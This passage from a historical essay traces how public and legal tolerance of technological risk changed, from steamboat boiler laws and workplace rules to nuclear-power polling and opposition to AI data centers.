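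This frightened car dealers, because speed was much of what they were selling. They campaigned hard in Cincinnati, and voters rejected the proposal by a wide margin. Norton describes how dealers, motoring clubs and manufacturers then set out to change what people thought streets were for. They popularised the word "jaywalker", from a slang term for a country bumpkin, to describe people who still crossed the street wherever they liked. The manufacturers' trade association offered newspapers a free service that turned reporters' notes on local crashes into finished articles, which increasingly blamed pedestrians. Motoring clubs paid for safety lessons that taught children to stay out of the road. Los Angeles restricted where pedestrians could cross in 1925, and a model traffic law of 1928 spread similar rules to other cities.

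By 1930 road deaths had reached about 31,000 a year, but the demand for speed limiters had largely disappeared. Deaths per mile had fallen, which may be part of the reason. Norton attributes the change to the industry winning the argument over who was to blame for crashes. Wider car ownership was probably another cause. The United States had about one registered vehicle for every ten people in 1921 and one for every five in 1930. The typical pedestrian's family probably didn't own a car in 1921 but quite likely did by 1930. These explanations support each other, since new drivers had an interest in believing that careless pedestrians caused crashes.

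The Cincinnati vote is strong evidence that many city people put up with the danger of cars, even after a loud argument about it. But the children in the parades could not vote, and the adults who could might have wanted to drive.

### Workers who said nothing

Workers faced the worst of most industrial dangers, but the records contain few objections from them. Fressoz looked through three French working-class newspapers of the 1840s and found very few articles on accidents or health at work. In the lawsuits around Marseille, no factory worker complained about the fumes, and many testified that they were in good health.

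Workers who testified that the fumes had not harmed them were usually speaking for their employer. In Istres, another soda town near Marseille, the factory divided the population. Landlords and farmers were known as *plouvino* (white frost) and factory workers as *fumado* (smoke), and each side had its own church, fountain, shops and festivals. Anyone who complained about the factory risked losing their ties to the community as well as their job.

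Manufacturers also hired people whom local families would not miss. By 1820, 34 of the 72 workers in one Marseille soda works came from Genoa, and managers gave the most dangerous tasks to single foreign men. The Genoese workers' choice to come suggests that the wage was better than any on offer at home, but it is weak evidence that they accepted the danger. They may have known little about the fumes when they arrived, and employers kept recruiting abroad, which suggests that local people who did know about the fumes preferred other work.

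In Rouen in 1809, a police officer reported that workers choking on the vapour had to leave the factories. He gave their reaction one line, while a landowner's objection could fill a hundred pages in a court archive.

Workers were also blamed for accidents, much as pedestrians were later. French mining engineers attributed about a third of the steam boiler explosions they investigated between 1827 and 1848 to workers' mistakes, while English insurers in the 1850s blamed workers for only one in ten. Part of the gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' boilers. Fressoz also suspects self-interest, because the French engineers inspected the boilers too and were partly at fault if a worn plate caused an explosion. The boiler's attendant had often died and could not dispute their account.

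So workers' silence is poor evidence of whether they accepted the dangers willingly or were secretly outraged. Some were no doubt proud of doing dangerous work, and others probably never thought about it much.

### People who took the risk gladly

There is also plenty of evidence that people accepted such dangers willingly. After smallpox killed Louis XV of France in 1774, his grandson and successor, Louis XVI, promptly had himself inoculated, although there was a small chance it would kill him. In 1862 the British scientist James Glaisher passed out in a balloon several miles up and nearly died, but he kept making ascents. *Gasworks, Ballooning and the Visual Gas Field*, an article on the London gas industry, describes ballooning in the city as a mixture of spectacle and deadly risk.

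Gas itself was very popular. By the middle of the nineteenth century, 760 towns in Britain and Ireland had at least one gasworks, according to the historian Thorsheim, and London had 2,000 miles of gas mains. Householders paid to bring an explosive gas into their homes because they wanted better light, and many of them must have read about explosions.

People who used gaslight could still object to the gasworks. In the 1850s about a hundred plaintiffs, some of whom may well have used gaslight themselves, sued the Marseille gas company for contaminating their wells. The company decided that it was cheaper to pay them than to seal its tar tanks.

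## How did accidents lead to stricter safety rules?

In the 1820s, a farmer near Marseille had to sue the soda works after its fumes ruined his trees. By the 1970s, an American who opposed a planned power station could read an official forecast of its effects, speak at a hearing and ask a court to stop construction before it started. Once the plant was built, inspectors checked it against written limits.

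This change suggests an institutional explanation for the apparent fall in risk tolerance. Accidents led to laws, the laws created permanent staffs of inspectors and rule-writers, and those staffs kept tightening the rules between accidents. On this account, the law came to permit less risk regardless of how the public felt, and people gained new ways to refuse risks even though they were no more timid than their grandparents.

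### Boilers on the western rivers

American steamboats had high-pressure boilers, which suited rivers where fuel was plentiful and skilled engineers were scarce, but the boilers sometimes burst. The first deadly explosion came in 1816 in Ohio, and over the next three decades 185 steamboats blew up on western waters, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

People asked for steamboat safety rules almost at once. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked so that the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the recommendation. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, but a state could do little about boats that crossed its borders. After an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbor in 1824, a bill reached the House of Representatives but failed there.

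Nobody yet understood why boilers burst. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. After about 60 people died on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* at Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They found that no hydrogen formed, and that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as well as a sudden one.

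The Senate passed a steamboat safety bill in January 1838, but the House did not act until the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) puts the dead at 151, though *Invention & Technology*'s figures for passengers and survivors imply more than 180. The bill became law in July.

The historian John G. Burke, who made the case famous in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), thought that boiler explosions had overcome a deep American belief that government may help business but never restrain it. Some congressmen did express this belief, but *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) finds little evidence that it delayed the law. A House committee in 1832 mainly doubted that Congress knew enough to tell people how to build a boiler. If Mashaw is right, much of the delay reflects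 ignorance about boilers. Even if Burke is right, Americans' reluctance to regulate doesn't show that they accepted the danger.

The Act of 1838 hardly worked. Owners had to get boilers inspected every six months, but the inspectors were whoever a district judge picked, often from far away. The law did not specify what inspectors should check. They lived on five-dollar fees from the owners, so they competed for customers, and a captain with a bad boiler could go on to a more lenient port. Captains and engineers whose negligence killed someone faced prosecution for manslaughter, but juries would not convict for simple carelessness. In ten years federal prosecutors brought 18 cases under the Act and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted escaped all or part of their penalty.

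In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents told Congress that no device would solve the problem of steamboat accidents. He wanted the government to examine and license engineers, as the army already examined its doctors. He remarked that a bad steamboat engineer killed many people at once, while a bad doctor killed them one at a time.

Congress passed a much stronger law in August 1852, again after a run of disasters. An encyclopedia article, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, says seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the preceding eight months. That looks too high, because Langlois and colleagues' figures imply 238 deaths from explosions in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most explosions happened.

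The 1852 Act required each main port to have two inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, who now drew a salary. Every year they had to test each high-pressure boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack without exploding. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, as the Philadelphia panel had proposed 35 years earlier. The Act also required engineers and pilots to hold licences, which they could lose.

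A board of nine supervising inspectors ran the system and could add rules without a new disaster or a new vote in Congress. It began doing so before the law took effect. It told local inspectors to require a notice in every cabin showing where the life preservers were, and later barred them from approving preservers filled with cork dust.

### Did the boiler law work?

The inspectors' own figures, which the *Baltimore Sun* printed in 1857, showed 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier number came from newspapers, which tended to exaggerate. Langlois and colleagues rebuilt the record from shipping directories and estimated how far people travelled. Their yearly figures for boiler explosions on the western rivers add up as follows.

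| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–39 | 70 | 809 | 19 | 219 |
| 1840–49 | 102 | 839 | 10 | 78 |
| 1850–52 | 42 | 644 | 8 | 118 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

Steamboat travel had been getting safer long before 1852. Boat builders were replacing cast iron with wrought iron in boiler heads, and a new kind of pump kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 law but a large one from the 1852 law. They calculated that if the earlier trend had continued, the number of explosions per mile would have been more than four times the actual figure in 1853, but less than twice the actual figure in 1860. Over those eight years, that comes to about 130 explosions instead of 47. The law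 therefore seems to have sped up an improvement that was already under way.

Steamboat owners complained in 1840 that Congress was regulating them just as their boats were becoming safer, much as Wildavsky complained about modern industry nearly 140 years later. The boats were becoming safer per mile travelled, but people were travelling so much more that explosions killed about as many people in the 1840s as in the 1830s. A newspaper reader in Cincinnati would have seen no improvement.

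Owners also helped shape the second law. Western owners wanted the government to take over the cost of inspections, and businessmen pushed for engineers to be licensed. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped an 1838 provision that treated any explosion as evidence of negligence. Owners of boats that the law did not cover later asked for inspections anyway. So rules can tighten partly because they suit the industry, even when the public has not become more fearful.

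Enforcement of strict rules also weakens over time. In June 1904 a fire on the excursion steamer *General Slocum* killed about 1,000 people in New York, most of them women and children on a church outing. Inspectors had passed the ship the month before, although the cork in many of its life preservers had crumbled to dust. The United States Commission of Investigation examined the disaster, then studied the whole inspection service and tabulated defects in life-saving equipment on other vessels in New York harbor.

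Explosions did not always lead to state inspection. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) examines boilers on land in Britain, where Parliament held inquiries but left inspection to insurers and associations of boiler owners. An 1882 Act provided only for an official investigation after each explosion. In the United States, the steamboat law did not cover factory boilers. Massachusetts wrote the first thorough state code for them in 1907, two years after a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

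### Railways, workplaces and the new agencies

Lawmakers tended to act faster after a single large disaster than after deaths that came one or two at a time. In June 1889, runaway carriages full of Sunday-school children collided with another train near Armagh in Ireland, and about 80 people died. Within eleven weeks, Parliament passed a law that let the government require automatic brakes on passenger trains and signalling that kept two trains off the same stretch of track. In the United States, trainmen were killed in ones and twos while coupling cars by hand. Campaigners spent well over a decade asking for a remedy before Congress required automatic couplers and power brakes in 1893, and the railways then had until 1900 to comply.

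For most of the nineteenth century, courts also assumed that workers had agreed to the dangers of their jobs. In 1842 the chief justice of Massachusetts, Lemuel Shaw, ruled against a railway engineer who had lost a hand through a switchman's mistake. Shaw reasoned that the man had accepted the ordinary risks of the job and that his wages paid him for them. Workers' compensation, which Britain adopted in 1897 and most American states between 1911 and 1920, largely ended this assumption. An injured worker received a fixed payment without proving that anyone was at fault, and usually gave up the right to sue for more. The system did not forbid any dangerous job, but it made employers pay for each accident. Many employers supported it, partly because juries had become unpredictable.

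Between 1966 and 1972 Congress began regulating safety in much of American life, as it had on steamboats. The car safety law of 1966 followed Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and the news that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him. In 1970 Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency. A 1972 law created the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Like the steamboat board, each agency could write rules without waiting for a disaster.

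Coal mining is harder to explain with the institutional account. After the Monongah explosion of 1907, Congress created a Bureau of Mines that could do research but couldn't inspect a mine without the owner's consent. In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, also in West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and the following year Congress gave federal inspectors the power to fine operators and close dangerous sections. Farmington was a much smaller disaster than Monongah but led to a much stronger law, and the Bureau doesn't explain the difference because it had existed all along. Television viewers had seen the smoke and the waiting families, and early in 1969 tens of thousands of West Virginia miners went on strike over lung disease. Miners probably valued their lives no more in 1969 than in 1907, but far more people saw what happened to them, and they had more influence over legislators.

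### The power to delay

The new laws also gave people outside government more power. In 1962 the New York utility Consolidated Edison announced a hydroelectric plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. Local campaigners challenged its licence, and the federal commission that had granted it argued that they had no right to sue because they had no economic stake. An appeals court sided with the campaigners in 1965, and the company gave up the plan in 1980.

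The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a study of a major project's environmental effects before approving it. Citizens soon began suing over gaps in the studies. In 1971 one such case, about a reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, forced the Atomic Energy Commission to redo its reviews, and the commission licensed almost no new reactors for more than a year.

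A company that has borrowed $1 billion at 10 percent to build a plant pays $100 million in interest for each year that construction is stalled. A determined group with a good lawyer can impose that cost whether it represents ten neighbours or ten thousand, so a rise in the number of blocked projects is poor evidence that more people object.

Accidents sometimes gave local governments the same power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, concluded that nobody could safely evacuate its part of Long Island and refused to take part in an emergency plan for the nearly finished Shoreham plant. The plant cost about $6 billion, but its owner agreed in 1989 to close it, and it never entered commercial service.

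Such rights were not entirely new, as the rich neighbours of the Paris gasholder had shown in 1823, but their victory did not last. The American laws of the 1970s remained in force and let people bring a case even if they had no property at stake.

### Writing the limit down as a number

Until the 1980s, regulators rarely said what chance of death they were willing to allow. In Britain, a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell changed this. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran it, recommended in 1986 that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it thought tolerable, so that the public could argue about them. The Health and Safety Executive responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

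The document sets the highest tolerable risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for any large group of workers and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public living near a hazardous plant. A risk of 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", meaning nobody need spend more to reduce it as long as the precautions stay in place. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would be unreasonably expensive. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the scheme beyond nuclear power.

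The British ceiling would have allowed about 725 deaths in American coal mines in 1910, roughly a quarter of the actual number. American mines did not fall below the ceiling until the 1970s. The 2025 death rate, about 1 in 7,800, is well below it but still some 130 times the broadly acceptable level, so a British regulator would expect the mine owners to keep looking for improvements.

The ceilings partly reflect how safe British life had already become, so the same method would have given a different answer in 1910, however shocking the standard of that time looks by comparison. The Health and Safety Executive chose 1 in 1,000 a year for workers because it was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted in the 1980s. It divided that figure by ten to set the public's ceiling, which happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. An American official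 using the same method at the start of the century would have found railway trainmen dying at 7 per 1,000 a year and might have set the workers' ceiling at that level.

Public inquiries also led to stricter risk limits. Michael Barnes, who ran the inquiry into another reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living nearby. The regulator kept 1 in 10,000 as the general ceiling for large plants but adopted Barnes's figure, which is ten times stricter, as the benchmark for new nuclear stations.

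In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals rather than binding limits. For an average person living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. In practice the commission treats these as annual risks of about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. Both are far below the British ceiling, but they are targets for an average neighbour, while the ceiling is a limit for the person most at risk.

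A stricter legal limit doesn't always mean less tolerance for risk. Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, lists the country's legal limits on radiation. From 1986 the limit was 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 5 for members of the public. From 2000 the limits were 20 and 1. In between, scientists had raised their estimate of the harm. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice shaped the British limits, put the chance of a fatal cancer at 1.25 percent per sievert (1,000 millisieverts). In 1990 it put the chance at 4 percent for workers and 5 percent for the whole population. By the estimates of the time, a year at the worker limit carried a 1 in 1,600 chance of eventual death under the old rules and a 1 in 1,250 chance under the new ones. For the public, the chance went from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 20,000. The legal doses fell by 60 percent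 for workers and 80 percent for the public, but the chance of death that regulators thought they were allowing hardly changed.

### Europe and the United States since 1970

According to The Regulatory Review, American rules on health, safety and the environment tended to be stricter than European ones for the three decades before about 1990, and European rules have tended to be stricter since. The Scholars Strategy Network links the change to American Republicans turning against regulation while European conservatives did not. It calls the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 the last major American environmental law. Congress did strengthen its chemicals law in 2016, but the general point holds.

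Accounts like these rely on famous examples. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid that. They gathered 403 lists of risks from 252 publications and removed duplicates and entries from other regions, which left 2,878 risks, from pesticides to police work. They then drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules on each risk, scoring +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States, and 0 for a tie or a lack of information. The researchers also weighted each score by their confidence in it.

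The average over the whole period was close to zero. Europe became somewhat stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the weighted average rose by only 0.06 between the first five years and the last five, equivalent to 3 of the 100 risks moving from stricter in America to stricter in Europe. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. On 33 the two sides were level throughout, though the researchers had found no rules at all for 12 of those. *The Reality of Precaution*, a later book that Wiener and Hammitt helped to edit, reached a similar conclusion. Fabry and Garbasso (2014) summarize it as finding both sides cautious about some risks and relaxed about others.

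This is good evidence against the idea that one continent has become much more timid than the other. It can't show whether both have become more timid, because the scores would have stayed the same if each side had doubled the strictness of every rule. The study also counted written rules without measuring their enforcement, and it weighted trivial and deadly risks equally.

### Do rules only accumulate?

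Safety rules may tend to accumulate because an agency has to justify removing a rule as well as adding one. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not given adequate reasons, and the government reinstated the requirement the next year.

But legislators have repealed many safety rules. In 1838 Congress ordered steamboat owners to replace their hemp rudder ropes with iron rods or chains, and withdrew the order in 1843 because the iron made the boats hard to steer. Most new American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this requirement, and Congress banned it in October 1974. In 1976 Congress stopped threatening to withhold highway money from states without motorcycle helmet laws, and more than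 twenty states repealed or weakened theirs over the next few years. Congress abolished the national speed limit in 1995.

Those last three rules restricted what people did in their own vehicles, and people pushed back. This fits Starr's finding that people accept much more danger from things they choose. Rules on factories and food have lasted better, though they are not permanent. A 1958 law banned any amount of a food additive that caused cancer in animals, and the ban became stricter in practice as better instruments detected smaller traces. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from it and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

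Nuclear power, which is subject to some of the strictest rules, is now the main test of whether such rules will be loosened. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. The same month the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies when opponents challenge an environmental study. Polls by then showed growing support for nuclear power, which may have contributed to these changes. The government's wish for more electricity also contributed.

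A less noticed 2023 rule lets companies applying to build small reactors base the emergency planning zone on the radiation an accident might release. In some cases the zone may extend no farther than the plant's own fence. A county next to such a plant would lose the power that Suffolk County used against Shoreham.

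## What do opinion polls show since 1945?

Polls are a more direct guide than safety laws to what people will put up with, and the longest American record concerns nuclear power. But few of the questions mention risk. Pollsters have mostly asked whether people favour building or using reactors. People may object because of the danger, the price or the effect on the view, and others who think reactors just as dangerous may support them because the country needs electricity.

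### Hopes for the atom

In 1945 the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans when industry would put atomic power to everyday use. Nearly half expected it within ten years, and another 22 percent expected it in 11 to 50 years. According to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, an account of polls in the Roper Center's archive, the few worries people had were about nuclear war, not accidents or waste.

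In a 1957 survey, 20 percent thought nuclear power almost sure to bring mankind great benefits, 56 percent thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely, and 14 percent doubted that people would. By 1964 opinion had cooled a little, with some 45 percent expecting nuclear power to be a benefit to mankind and 28 percent expecting a curse.

These answers were hopeful, but in 1957 most people's hope was conditional. The 1964 question could bring to mind bombs as well as power stations, and it was asked two years after the Cuban missile crisis, so some of the 28 percent may have been afraid of war. None of the three questions was about accepting a reactor nearby, so comparing these answers with later ones about a local plant would exaggerate how much people's views changed.

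### A reactor near home

In June 1976, 45 percent of Americans told Gallup they would be against a nuclear plant within five miles of their home. The figure was 60 percent in April 1979, days after the accident at Three Mile Island, and 73 percent in June 1986, two months after the explosion at Chernobyl. Gallup has asked about local plants again since 2001, but with a different question.

The share of people without an opinion also changed, which makes the raw percentages harder to compare. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, a review of about 230 surveys for the US Department of Energy, used an index that leaves out the undecided. It divides the percentage in favour by the combined percentage in favour and opposed, then multiplies by 100, so a score of 50 means that the two sides are equal. The last column below gives this index for the Gallup figures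 for 1976 to 1986 and the Gallup (2026) figures for later years, counting "not against" as "in favour".

| Date | Question | Opposed (%) | In favour or not against (%) | No opinion (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | Old | 45 | 42 | 13 | 48 |
| April 1979 | Old | 60 | 33 | 7 | 35 |
| June 1986 | Old | 73 | 23 | 4 | 24 |
| March 2001 | New | 63 | 34 | 3 | 35 |
| March 2004 | New | 59 | 37 | 4 | 39 |
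| March 2005 | New | 63 | 35 | 2 | 36 |
| March 2006 | New | 55 | 42 | 3 | 43 |
| March 2007 | New | 59 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| March 2026 | New | 53 | 45 | 2 | 46 |

Americans appear almost exactly as willing to live near a reactor in 2026 as in 1976, but the polls used different questions. The old question placed the plant within five miles and asked people whether they would be against it "or not", so it named only opposition. The new question leaves "your area" undefined, offers four answers from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and mentions a benefit, electricity for the country. Each of these changes probably lowers reported opposition. Some or all of the ten-point drop in opposition between 1986 and 2001 may be due to the new wording, and opposition in 2026 might well exceed the 1976 level if Gallup revived the old question.

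Changes in opinion are safer to interpret when the question wording stays the same. Opposition rose by 28 points in the ten years to 1986 and fell by ten points in the 25 years after 2001. The fall is real but modest, since the 2006 and 2026 results are within sampling error of each other. Strong opposition fell from 44 percent in 2001 to 34 percent in 2026.

Accidents explain only part of the earlier rise. Rankin and colleagues also describe a series of polls, run by three firms for a single sponsor, in which opposition to a local nuclear plant rose from 25 percent in 1971 to 41 percent in August 1978 and 63 percent in 1980. Sixteen of those 38 points came before Three Mile Island, although the firms changed the question format after 1977. Support for building more nuclear plants somewhere in the United States showed no trend from 1975 to early 1979, when Cambridge Reports, another polling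 firm, found between 45 and 58 percent in favour every time it asked. Opposition to local plants had therefore begun to rise several years before Americans turned against nuclear plants in general.

The sociologist Rosa writes in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that most Americans already opposed a local nuclear plant before Three Mile Island. A Harris poll from October 1978 supports this, with 55 percent against a plant within five miles. But in an August 1978 poll, 43 percent accepted a local nuclear plant and 41 percent did not. That poll asked people to suppose that some kind of power plant had to be built in their area, and then asked whether a nuclear one would be all right. People who expect a power plant anyway may prefer a nuclear one to a coal one.

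Rankin and colleagues pointed out that people who object to a reactor within five miles might object just as much to an aluminium smelter. Voters also accepted existing plants more readily than hypothetical ones. In 1980, when one poll series showed more than 60 percent opposed to having a reactor nearby, Maine's voters rejected a proposal to close the state's only nuclear plant. Missouri and South Dakota also rejected restrictions, while Oregon voted to halt new plants until the federal government had a place to dispose of the waste.

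### Nuclear power in general

Since 1994, Gallup has asked a separate question about using nuclear energy to provide electricity. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts support at 57 percent in 1994, about half in 2001 and a record 62 percent in 2010. Support fell to 44 percent in 2016, the only time a majority was opposed, and was 61 percent in 2025.

U.S. support for nuclear energy reached a low point in 2016, which did not follow an accident. In *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, Riffkin reports that 57 percent were in favour a few days before the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, and a similar majority a year later. Riffkin thought cheap gasoline explained the 2016 drop, because it made people less worried about energy and so less likely to see a need for reactors.

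Other evidence also suggests that people accept a technology more readily when they think they need it. In a national survey from around 1980, Rankin and colleagues found that people's attitudes to a nearby nuclear plant depended almost as much on whether they thought nuclear power was necessary to escape dependence on Arab oil as on their beliefs about reactor safety. According to IEEE Spectrum, 59 percent of Californians wanted more nuclear power in May 2001, during rolling blackouts, while national support in those years was between 46 and 52 percent.

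The latest rise in support for nuclear energy fits Riffkin's explanation less well. Support rose from 2022 to 2025, while the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the supply and price of energy fell from 47 to 35 percent. Worry about energy can't have been the only cause, although Gallup suggests that high inflation since 2021 may have contributed.

Pew Research Center and Gallup have both found the recent rise in American support for nuclear power, using different questions. According to Pew's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*, the share of Americans who favour more nuclear plants rose from 43 percent in 2020 to about 59 percent in 2025. Pew's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42 and 32 percent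 in 2022. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 46 percent wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest figure since Gallup began asking in 2013.

Support for nuclear power may have risen because Americans think it is less dangerous than they used to, rather than because they tolerate more danger. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that concerns about health, safety and nuclear waste have generally eased since 2018. Similarly, many of those who turned against reactors in the 1970s may have come to think they were more dangerous, without becoming less tolerant of danger.

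Many more people support nuclear power in general than support a plant nearby, but few hold the "not in my backyard" position of wanting more nuclear power while opposing a local plant. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 71 percent of those who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power also favoured a plant in their own area. The other 29 percent, who opposed a local plant or had no opinion, make up about 13 percent of all adults. Much of the rest of the local opposition came from people who did not want more nuclear power anywhere.

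### How much the wording matters

Pollsters can get very different answers from the same public in the same year. Rosa cites two national polls from March 1999, one in which 26 percent favoured building more nuclear plants and another in which 42 percent favoured nuclear power as a way of dealing with the pollution that causes climate change. Only 3 percent gave no answer to the second question, while 14 percent were undecided on the first.

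Poll questions that mention a benefit tend to attract support. In ecoAmerica's November 2026 report, 81 percent of Americans thought it important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar to help provide affordable electricity. Someone who opposes reactors but likes wind power and low bills could easily agree, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would welcome a reactor.

Even nearly identical questions can produce different results. In 2025, 35 percent of Gallup's respondents opposed the use of nuclear energy, compared with 28 percent in a survey by Bisconti Research, which advises on how to win support for nuclear power. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found 77 percent in favour and 23 percent opposed. These add up to 100, so the survey seems not to have allowed for people without an opinion. Its respondents came from an online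 panel, while Gallup interviews by telephone. The two methods may reach different people or encourage different answers.

Bisconti argues that Gallup's phrase "in your area" is misleading because it makes city dwellers imagine a reactor in the middle of town. Bisconti instead asked about adding a small reactor next to one of the existing plants nearest the respondent's home, and 70 percent found that acceptable. City dwellers may well picture a reactor in town, but the nearest existing plant may be hundreds of miles away, so Bisconti's question also measures whether people mind a reactor far from home.

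In 2025 Bisconti showed people a graph comparing how steadily reactors, dams, wind farms and solar farms generate electricity, then repeated its question about nuclear energy. Opposition dropped from 28 to 15 percent. Some respondents were probably being polite to the pollster, but the drop was larger than the change in opposition over 25 years on Gallup's local question. Support was much firmer among people who said they felt very well informed, 75 percent of whom were strongly in favour, though supporters may be more likely to consider themselves well informed.

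Rankin and colleagues placed most confidence in comparisons where the same firm asked the same question at different times. By that standard, Americans' opposition to nuclear power certainly grew in the 1970s and early 1980s and shrank between 2016 and 2025. It is harder to tell whether it shrank much between 1986 and 2001. Bisconti's series suggests a long recovery, with support rising from about half of Americans in 1983 to about three-quarters in 2026. But the series now uses an online panel, which was not possible in 1983, so the method has changed even if the question has stayed the same.

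### The same turn in Australia

Australia has never had a nuclear power station, and its laws forbid building one. In 2011 the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, asked Australians whether the country should build nuclear plants to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. About 62 percent were against and 35 percent in favour, though the poll came within weeks of the Fukushima disaster. In the institute's 2024 poll, 61 percent were in favour of using nuclear power alongside other sources of energy and 37 percent were against.

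The 2024 question was milder, since agreeing to nuclear power "alongside other sources" is a weak commitment. The institute also asked about lifting the ban on nuclear power, and support rose from 47 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2022. That is a small rise in a short series, but it is in the same direction as the American polls. *Cross-party interest in Australian nuclear future, poll suggests* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Australians thought nuclear power should be considered as part of the country's energy future. The campaign group Nuclear for Australia commissioned that poll, and people can agree that nuclear power should be considered without supporting its use.

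### A riskier world than twenty years ago?

*Risk in a complex society* (1980), a survey by the pollster Louis Harris for the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, found that 78 percent of Americans thought people faced more risk than they had 20 years earlier, and only 6 percent thought they faced less. Writers on risk have often repeated this finding about technology and modern life as a whole. Holmes (1995), in an article on business and risk, presented both figures as current, without giving a date or naming the survey.

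The Harris survey is good evidence that Americans in 1980 felt less safe than they thought their parents had been, but weak evidence that attitudes had changed. Harris asked people to compare 1980 with their memories, and no pollster had asked the same question in 1960. The question, as Holmes gives it, does not mention technology, so people could count crime or nuclear war too. Those who felt less safe around machines were also partly right, because more Americans died on the roads in 1980 than in 1960, though the roads had become safer per mile.

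Answers to questions about science have changed less than one might expect from the Harris result. Surveys for the National Science Foundation have asked since 1979 whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its harms, and roughly seven in ten Americans have said they do nearly every time. Opposition to local reactors peaked during these years, so many people who opposed a reactor near them must have thought well of science. On a different question, Pew found that the share of Americans who said science had had a mostly positive effect on society fell from 73 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023. That drop came during and after the Covid-19 pandemic and was larger among Republicans, so it may have more to do with lockdowns and vaccines than with machines.

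### Data centers

The data centers that run artificial intelligence can use a great deal of land, electricity and water. In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans about a local AI data center in almost the same words as its question about a local nuclear plant. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent opposed the data center, 18 points more than opposed a nuclear plant.

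In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons. Half mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned electricity. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI itself. By contrast, opponents of nuclear energy in Bisconti's survey mostly mentioned safety, and the word "dangerous" stood out in their answers.

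So a large majority can reject a technology without expecting it to kill anyone nearby. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, describes a poll that makes the kind of comparison Rankin and colleagues had wanted for reactors. The polling firm Public First asked about ten things that might be built in people's communities. Data centers came last, with 26 percent in support and 46 percent opposed. For a road or highway, 48 percent were in support and 18 percent opposed, although a new road is far more likely to kill a local resident than a data center is. People benefit from a road every day, while a data center uses water and electricity mostly to serve customers elsewhere.

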